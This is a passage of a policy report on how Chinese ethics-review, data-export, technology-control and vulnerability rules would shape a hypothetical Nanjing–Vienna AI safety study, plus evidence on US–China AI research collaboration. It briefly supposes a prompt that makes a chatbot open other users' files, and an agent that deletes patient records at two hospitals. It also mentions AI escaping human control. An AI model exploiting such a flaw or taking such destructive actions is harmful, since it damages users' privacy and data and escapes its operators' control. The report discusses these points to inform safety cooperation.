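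The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application, and can extend this for complex cases. Geopolitechs lists the possible decisions as approval, approval after modification and disapproval. The Chinese term for the second is *xiugai hou zaishen*, "review again after modification", so a project sent back for changes has to be reviewed again. An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal. If the committee thinks the risk is no greater than in everyday life, two members can review the project under a simplified procedure. Nanjing should not count on this, because the project involves 40,000 people's conversations.

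Some work needs a second review by outside experts, which takes up to another 30 days. The list covers the development of:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that threaten safety or health

All three entries concern development, so testing the company's model appears to fall outside them. If Nanjing retrained the checkpoint to see whether its safeguards still worked afterward, the second entry might apply, since a popular chatbot can plausibly influence opinion. The university would have to decide, because the rule is unclear on this point. According to China Electronics News, universities directly under central bodies apply for this second review to the ministry above them, while others apply locally.

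Article 18 allows collaborating institutions to recognise each other's ethics reviews. This could save a second Chinese university from repeating the review, but it is unlikely to let Nanjing rely on Vienna's approval. For anything they do not cover, the AI measures refer back to the general measures, which require the review prescribed in each country. Local practice may also vary. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

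### The chat logs and the annotators

Once it has ethics approval, Nanjing can send the filtered logs without going to the CAC, because 40,000 people is below the limit of 100,000 for non-sensitive information. Article 10 of the 2024 *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) still requires notice, consent and an impact assessment.

The CAC explained in July 2026 how to obtain separate consent. Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026) lists a signed document, a pop-up confirmation, and a reply by email or text message as ways to obtain it. The company could show its users two pop-ups, one about sharing with Nanjing and the other about sending the logs to Vienna.

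All of this depends on the filter removing users' health details. If it misses them for 1% of users, Nanjing is exporting sensitive information about 400 people and needs a standard contract or certification. Any filter will probably miss some details in 40,000 open-ended conversations, so the contract is the realistic minimum.

The required documents include identity papers for the exporter's legal representative, according to Stephenson Harwood's 2023 note on the first filing guide, *中华人民共和国发布《个人信息出境标准合同备案指南》*. A professor therefore cannot submit the file alone.

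One filing can cover a year of transfers to Vienna if Nanjing reasonably estimates the total, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025). If Vienna plans to pass the logs to anyone else abroad, such as a colleague in Berlin, the contract's appendix must disclose it.

Now suppose Nanjing does not filter the logs, because the project is about how the chatbot treats people who are ill. What matters then is how many users reveal something sensitive:

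| Share of users with sensitive details | People | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | Standard contract or certification |
| 20% | 8,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| 25% | 10,000 | Security assessment |
| 30% | 12,000 | Security assessment |

The assessment has a nominal limit of 57 working days. If Nanjing waits for ethics approval before applying and both steps take the full time allowed, they will take at least three and a half months, not counting preparation. Nanjing can save time by preparing both applications together.

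Nanjing may not split 12,000 people's logs between two contracts to avoid the assessment, because the official filing guide forbids dividing the numbers. It is less clear whether Nanjing may send 6,000 people's logs in December and another 6,000 in January. The count restarts on 1 January, so neither year would reach the limit, but the CAC could reasonably treat a planned division of one dataset as the same kind of avoidance.

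The 300 annotators barely change the total. Vienna does not pay them, so their names and bank details can stay in Nanjing. To study why annotators disagree, Vienna needs only a code, an age band, a level of education and perhaps a home province for each person. This is still personal information, because Nanjing can match the codes to names. Adding religion would make it sensitive. Adding disability might too, because the standard contract also lists "specific identity" as sensitive without defining the term.

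The exemption for staff management does not cover this transfer. Arnold & Porter report that the CAC limits it to information needed to manage employees, and Vienna is not managing employees. According to Hunton, the CAC clarified in its July 2026 answers that an exporter must give notice but does not need consent if another legal basis, such as a contract, covers the transfer. But paying annotators does not require a study of disagreement, so Nanjing should still obtain their consent.

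In the same answers, the CAC appears to judge necessity strictly. It lets a company send job applicants' CVs to its foreign headquarters only if the headquarters takes part in the hiring decision, and then only the details the headquarters needs. By analogy, Vienna should receive the annotators' backgrounds only if its own researchers will analyse them.

### The prompts and the outputs

The 5,000 prompts are real users' words, so Nanjing must treat them like the logs. They don't raise the count of people, because those users are already included. If the researchers had invented the prompts, the text of the rules would clearly allow them to be sent to Vienna without a data-export procedure. Prompts that a model produces by rewriting real conversations need more care, because a name or an unusual life story can remain in the rewritten version.

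The status of the 200,000 outputs is harder to settle because nobody collected them from a person. They can still contain personal information in several ways.

A chatbot's answer may repeat what the user wrote. If a woman gives her name and mentions her diabetes in a prompt, the chatbot may greet her by name and discuss her insulin. Even a general answer about insulin can reveal her illness if the file links it to her user number, so deleting names from the outputs does not help much if each row can still be traced to the logs.

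A model can also reproduce text from its training data, including a real person's telephone number or address. Answers about well-known people also count as personal information, because the legal definition covers any recorded information relating to an identified person, with no exception for celebrities. The law allows reasonable use of already public information without consent, but that information is still included in the export count.

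It is less clear whether false statements count as personal information. If the chatbot wrongly claims that a named professor in Wuhan has a criminal record, the claim probably counts, because the privacy law lets people demand the correction of inaccurate information about them, which implies that the law covers inaccurate information. An answer about an invented person does not count unless the details happen to fit someone real.

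Nanjing can search for names and numbers by software and have people read a sample. If readers find no personal information in 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Across 200,000 outputs, that still allows for up to 600 with personal information:

*3 ÷ 1,000 × 200,000 = 600*

A clean sample therefore cannot prove that the outputs contain no sensitive personal information, and exporting such information about even one person requires a contract. The practical solution is to describe the outputs in the same standard contract as the logs. If the outputs come from invented prompts with no link to users, a university could reasonably decide that searching them and checking a sample is enough.

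### The checkpoint

The company owns the checkpoint, so it has to compare the model with MOFCOM's draft list. The model has 300 billion parameters, its compute is 9% of the threshold, and it ranks low, so it meets none of the three tests for size and ability. The company would therefore treat the checkpoint as freely exportable technology and register its contract with MOFCOM.

It is unclear whether the company's training data counts as important data under MOFCOM's draft. It is also unclear whether the weights contain personal information, since researchers can sometimes extract training text from a model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, but the Chinese rules do not settle the question. If weights did count as personal information, almost any large Chinese model would need a security assessment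 before release. Chinese companies regularly release open models, which suggests that officials do not read the law that way.

If the model ranked in the top ten, the company would have to register the export with MOFCOM before sending anything. It would also need a licence once a final list that included the top-ten test took effect. Under the October announcement, a company sending several listed technologies to one recipient at the same time can put them on one form.

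If the company had already released the model openly, Vienna could download it freely but would still need the unpublished checkpoint to learn when the harmful behaviour appeared during training.

### The draft paper and an unexpected flaw

The department in Nanjing should clear the draft before a Chinese author emails it to Vienna. The review will probably be short for an unclassified project on a commercial chatbot, but its length and outcome depend on the university. The 2018 deposit rule also applies if a foreign journal asks for the data.

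Suppose a member of the Nanjing group reads the outputs and notices that one prompt makes the chatbot open other users' files. This is probably a software vulnerability under the 2021 rules, so the group may tell the company at once but may not tell Vienna until the flaw is public. Until then, Nanjing has to hold back the prompt, the 40 answers to it and the paragraph about it in the draft, but it can still report an overall failure rate.

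If Vienna already has the outputs when Nanjing notices the flaw, the answer is unclear. Sending them was not a knowing disclosure, but pointing Vienna to the relevant row would be one.

### Ways to send less

Thibaut recommends several techniques to companies that handle Chinese health data, including synthetic data, secure research environments and federated learning. All of them would work for at least part of this project, but each would have drawbacks for the researchers.

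#### Synthetic data

The Nanjing team could replace the logs with invented conversations that have the same mix of topics, lengths and tones. The Vienna team could then develop its methods without seeing real users' conversations. But people misuse chatbots in ways that neither a researcher nor a model would invent, so the replacements would leave some of this out.

Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, used a related method at Peking University to study how buyers and sellers of data respond to legal risk. Because such deals are mostly hidden, they had language models make thousands of choices in place of people, then used the answers in a simulation of hospitals and AI companies. They based the simulation's rules on fieldwork from 2022 to 2025. The Nanjing group would also need to ground its work in real evidence, for example by checking in China that the synthetic conversations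 cause failures at about the same rate as the real ones.

#### Analysis inside China

Vienna's researchers could travel to Nanjing, read the logs there and take no data home. Under the CAC's October 2025 answers, as reported by Zhou, this does not count as a transfer. They could also write analysis programs in Vienna for Nanjing to run, and receive only totals.

Totals can hide the rare harms that a safety project is meant to find. To protect privacy, Nanjing might withhold any figure based on fewer than ten people. If the chatbot encouraged six of the 40,000 users to harm themselves, that rule would remove the most important result from the table. Vienna would also depend on Nanjing to notice errors in the data.

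#### Federated learning

In federated learning, each group trains a copy of the same model on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights. A coordinator averages the changes and sends the result back for another round. The usual average gives more influence to the group with more data:

*shared weights = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)*

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the two groups' weights, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of examples each group trained on. If Nanjing had 40,000 conversations and Vienna 10,000, Nanjing's weights would count for 80% of the average.

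Hospitals in China and Britain have worked this way. In 2021, the Unified CT-COVID AI Diagnostic Initiative published results from a model trained to recognise COVID-19 using 9,573 chest scans from 23 hospitals, without pooling the scans. The model found about 97% of cases in the Chinese test data but only 73% in the British data. The project predates China's export procedures, so it shows that the method works between the two countries but not how the CAC would treat it now.

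The method would suit a small program that detects harmful requests. It would not work for the company's checkpoint, because Vienna would need a copy of the weights to train it. Researchers have also shown that shared changes can reveal parts of the training data, so Nanjing could not assume that the changes contain no personal information.

#### Separate replication

The two groups could agree on a method, each recruit their own volunteers and exchange only the protocol, code and scores. In 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages from a common set of prompts, although China was not a member. For the two groups, this design needs the fewest permissions from the Chinese side, and an independent result is stronger evidence than two analyses of one dataset. But it costs nearly twice as much, and if the chatbot failed more often in Nanjing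 than in Vienna, the groups could not easily tell whether the cause was the language, the users or the annotators.

#### Publishing first

Publishing first is the simplest way to share a method under MOFCOM's draft, but Nanjing cannot do this with the chat logs because it would expose them to everyone. Public prompts also become less useful as a test, since developers can train their models to refuse those exact requests. Nanjing could publish 4,000 invented prompts and keep another 1,000 unpublished in China, then run the unpublished ones itself and send Vienna the scores.

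## How far the rules have held back joint AI safety work

The Nanjing and Vienna groups could lawfully share most of their material if they were patient with the paperwork. It is harder to establish whether real groups do the same. Researchers have often counted AI papers co-written by Chinese and Western researchers, but have rarely counted those on AI safety, and almost nobody has recorded what happened to projects that never produced a paper.

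### Joint papers in AI as a whole

American and Chinese researchers published 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, the year the two data laws came into force, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. That was about five times the 2010 figure and more than the 3,560 papers that American and British researchers published together. The United States has the most publications with Chinese co-authors, followed by Britain and then the EU as a whole, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

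More recent counts show no collapse in joint AI research. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis of publications up to 2024 by Daniel Hook, head of the research technology company Digital Science. Hook found that China was the leading AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union, and needed each of them less than they needed China.

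WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. A difference that small could easily be chance. The reporter searched the author lists with an AI coding tool and could not check every result by hand, so the figures may be slightly off.

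Longer data series do show collaboration peaking and then falling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak in 2017–2021 and call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the study found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, finds the same peak year in more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study.

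Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. ASPI adjusts joint output for the size of both countries' research:

*collaboration intensity = joint output ÷ √(country A's output × country B's output)*

If both countries double their research while joint output stays the same, the intensity falls by half, so a fall in intensity doesn't necessarily mean less joint work. Wagner's figures in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) show how much this matters for China. Chinese researchers published about 604,000 papers in all fields in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The number with no foreign author rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million, so the number with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 while their share fell from 23% to 18%.

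### The thin record on safety papers

*AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one, but gives no figure for articles with both. The definition is also very broad. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a trained model picks out anything close to AI safety or security, and it sometimes picks wrongly.

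Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting joint safety papers, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They found that China has been the most common foreign partner on American safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Their chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data was incomplete, so it ends just before the field grew rapidly. At the venues that *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025.

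Even complete data might not reveal a modest loss of joint work. If 2.7% of the 1,282 papers from 2025 had both American and Chinese authors, the same share as at NeurIPS, there would be about 34 such papers. A count that small varies by about six from year to year by chance, so six abandoned projects could go unnoticed.

In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 papers with American and Chinese authors, 5 with British and Chinese authors, and 29 with American and British authors. Only 60 papers in the dataset had Chinese authors, so more than a fifth of those had an American co-author. The small number of joint papers with China seems to be due more to how few Chinese researchers publish on bias than to any reluctance to work with foreigners.

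### Other reasons for a decline

If collaboration peaked in 2019, the Data Security Law of 2021 cannot have started the decline. Research also takes time to publish, so many of the papers missing in 2020 would have come from projects begun in 2019 or earlier.

American policy changed first. The Justice Department's China Initiative was meant to counter economic espionage, but The Wire China reports that it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Visa restrictions kept other Chinese scientists away. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told the magazine that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University had become very hard to find. Having fewer such students also reduces later collaboration, because students often keep writing papers with their former supervisors after they return home.

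During the pandemic, China kept its borders largely closed to foreign visitors from March 2020 until January 2023. Both data laws and the security assessment took effect in that period.

Western funding for joint research has also fallen. ASPI reports that Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Australian Research Council funding for projects with collaborators in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. In late 2025 the European Commission set conditions that essentially exclude Chinese institutions from core grants in sensitive fields under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, according to The Next Web (2026). In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to a list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". Of the 130 institutions on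 the list, 88 are Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

ASPI links the levelling-off of collaboration between Britain and China from 2021 to British research security policy, but China's Data Security Law took effect the same year, so dates alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

Wagner found that the foreign share of China's papers fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar subjects, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health fields. Wagner concludes that Western security policy did not drive researchers out of the most sensitive subjects. The pattern would also fit the Chinese data rules, since psychologists and nurses work with personal information far more than most computer scientists do. But the rules can explain only a small part of the fall in psychology,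 which had already lost 17 points by 2022, when the CAC first opened the security assessment.

Wagner also compared word frequencies in computer science abstracts before and after 2018. "Malware" became 83% less frequent in papers with a Chinese affiliation but only 11% less frequent worldwide, as might be expected if the 2021 vulnerability rules had made authors careful. However, the sample is small and the results are preliminary. Single words are also unreliable evidence, since "facial recognition" fell to zero in the Chinese papers while "face recognition" fell no faster than elsewhere.

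#### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers can also lose a joint publishing venue because of a Western rule. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released a handbook that barred papers from organisations under American sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a database that included dozens of Chinese entities. The China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers, and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend.

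The organisers reversed the rule within four days. In an apology quoted by Baptista for Reuters, they blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. The association still refused to count papers accepted in 2026 as academic achievements. A former area chair told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. Any fall in joint papers at this year's conference may therefore be unrelated to data law or the export catalogue.

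### The missing cases

The clearest documented effect of the Chinese rules is on research funding. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the German Research Foundation, the Swedish Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation had offered no new joint funding with China's main science funder since 2021 (*China's data protection rules prompt pause from major European research funders*, carried in The Standard). The three had put the equivalent of about $17 million into their last projects with the Chinese funder, on subjects such as the airborne spread of antibiotic resistance.

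The funders gave Chinese data law as their reason, citing concerns about access to the data and legal liability for themselves and the institutions they fund. The Swiss foundation said that without a clear definition of important data, researchers could hardly tell when a project might bring penalties. The German foundation called exporting such data "extremely difficult (if not virtually impossible)". That overstates the difficulty for exporters who complete the process, since the CAC had by then approved most of the important-data applications it had decided. But the funders had to consider hundreds of researchers, few of whom would have a lawyer to guide an application. A European official who had raised the problem with China's science ministry said the ministry told researchers to sort out any issues themselves.

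There appears to be no public account, from project leaders or anyone else, of a Chinese rule stopping, delaying or reshaping a joint AI safety project, dataset or paper. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since a brief remark in a Chinese-language interview or a paper's note on data availability would be easy to miss. The researchers who spoke to The Wire China about a chilling effect were referring to the fear of American scrutiny.

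The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the rules have not held back joint work. Suppose a professor in Hangzhou asks a university office whether chat logs can be sent to a partner in Montreal. The office doesn't know and suggests waiting. After two months the professor gives up and uses a public dataset, and the resulting paper mentions only that dataset. The CAC never receives an application, so it issues no refusal, and the professor doesn't want to criticise the office because the next project will need its approval. In another case, the Canadian group might have chosen a partner in Singapore instead.

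Wagner makes the same point about co-authorship data, which omit partnerships that never formed and so give only a lower limit on the effect of policy. Press reports also probably overstate Western barriers relative to Chinese ones, because American sanctions lists and prosecutions are public, whereas a Chinese university's refusal is usually an internal matter.

Better evidence could come from surveying researchers in both countries about plans they dropped and why, or from comparing the materials used in joint papers before and after 2021. If the data rules have limited joint work, joint papers that use new data from Chinese users should have declined relative to similar papers by Chinese authors alone, while joint papers that use public datasets should not have.

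### Three readings of the evidence

On the most pessimistic reading, the rules are a serious barrier because they are vague and because individuals pay for mistakes. An administrator who approves 20 exports a year, each with a 1% chance of displeasing a regulator, has about an 18% chance of trouble within the year:

*1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18*

Refusing carries no such risk. Thibaut stresses that approval for health data is still decided case by case and typically depends on a strong Chinese institution and repeated contact with regulators, which a small research group may not be able to manage. The funders' pause shows that the caution can spread even to agencies in Bern or Stockholm, over which Chinese regulators have little direct power.

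The pessimistic reading explains the behaviour of funders better than that of AI researchers. A funder has to sign an agreement with a Chinese state body and account for the money, whereas two professors can start a paper by emailing each other. If fear of the data laws had stopped most AI researchers, China probably would not have remained the leading partner of the United States, Britain and the EU in AI research in 2024.

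Optimists can reply that the rules rarely restrict safety researchers, who mostly use open models, public benchmarks and published papers. WIRED found Alibaba's Qwen models in 63 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with American authors, and Meta's Llama models in 106 papers with Chinese ones. None of those authors needed the CAC's permission to download a model. Methods also spread this way, since researchers can adopt a published method without a joint project. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones and use shared methods.

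Published safety papers can't fully show how far the rules have held back joint work, because they show only what researchers could do under those rules. Most of these papers probably do rely on public material, but some researchers may have chosen it because they could not get anything else. Downloading Qwen is also a poor substitute for working with its developers, since an American group can discover that the model gives dangerous advice, but only Alibaba can say which stage of training caused it.

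The remaining argument is that the rules do the most damage where cooperation would be most valuable, in testing models before release and sharing accident reports, because both depend on new, unpublished material. A Chinese conference body reported that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety evaluations of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. The body also called for shared testing tools and a cross-border early-warning system.

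The logic of this argument is strong, but the evidence is indirect. Chinese companies might withhold unreleased models even if no rule required it, as companies elsewhere often do. Western governments might object to their testers sharing methods with China. Removing the Chinese controls would not remove those obstacles, and nobody has yet shown which obstacle stops a given test first.

### What each topic would expose

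The three readings imply different things about which topics are easy to work on together, and the study by Bucknall and colleagues helps to check them. It rates four areas of technical safety on whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The ratings are judgements by researchers at Western institutions about national security risk, not Chinese law. The table lists the ratings for exposing information beside the Chinese rules that seem most relevant.

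| Area | Bucknall and colleagues' rating | Chinese rules most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and standards | Minimal | Few; the draft catalogue offers an automatic licence for work on international standards |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Minimal to moderate | Few for mathematical methods; important data and draft technology controls for details of chips or data centres |
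| Shared infrastructure | Moderate | Few for open-source testing software; the same controls for details of existing computing clusters |
| Evaluations | Moderate | Few for invented prompts; vulnerability rules and draft technology controls for tests of cyberattacks |

Optimism about joint work is justified where two groups can rely on knowledge that both already have, as when they agree on what a company's safety plan should contain or what counts as an AI incident. The sensitivity of joint evaluations depends on what they test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing a model for false or biased answers need not reveal anything sensitive, while testing its ability to attack computers can require specialist knowledge that a government would protect.

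How Chinese law treats a study also depends on the material it uses, which the ratings leave out. A study of biased answers has a mild subject, but if it uses real conversations from Chinese users, it needs their consent and probably a standard contract. Testing whether an open Chinese model would help someone build a weapon is far more alarming, yet a foreign group can do it on its own computers without exporting anything from China.

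The joint work that officials find easiest to endorse may be the hardest to carry out in detail. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, predicts that proposals about AI escaping human control will gain little traction with Chinese authorities, and that work against criminals and terrorists who use AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks may be more viable. But those are the subjects on which the two sides would have the most to hide. Chinese authorities may already be becoming more receptive to work on loss of control, since AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk.

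MOFCOM's draft would restrict sending some models' weights abroad but not access through an API, so it would not rule out foreign testing before release. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure environments that keep test questions private during an evaluation, which would help testers who don't want the company to train on the questions.

Incident reports are harder to share. If a Chinese company's agent deleted patient records at two hospitals because of a fault that agents elsewhere may share, the company could normally tell a foreign developer that the accidents had occurred. But the full log, which would let the developer look for the same fault, might contain patients' details and an undisclosed vulnerability. If an authority had classed the log as important data, the security assessment alone could take 57 working days, while the developer would need the warning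 within a few days.
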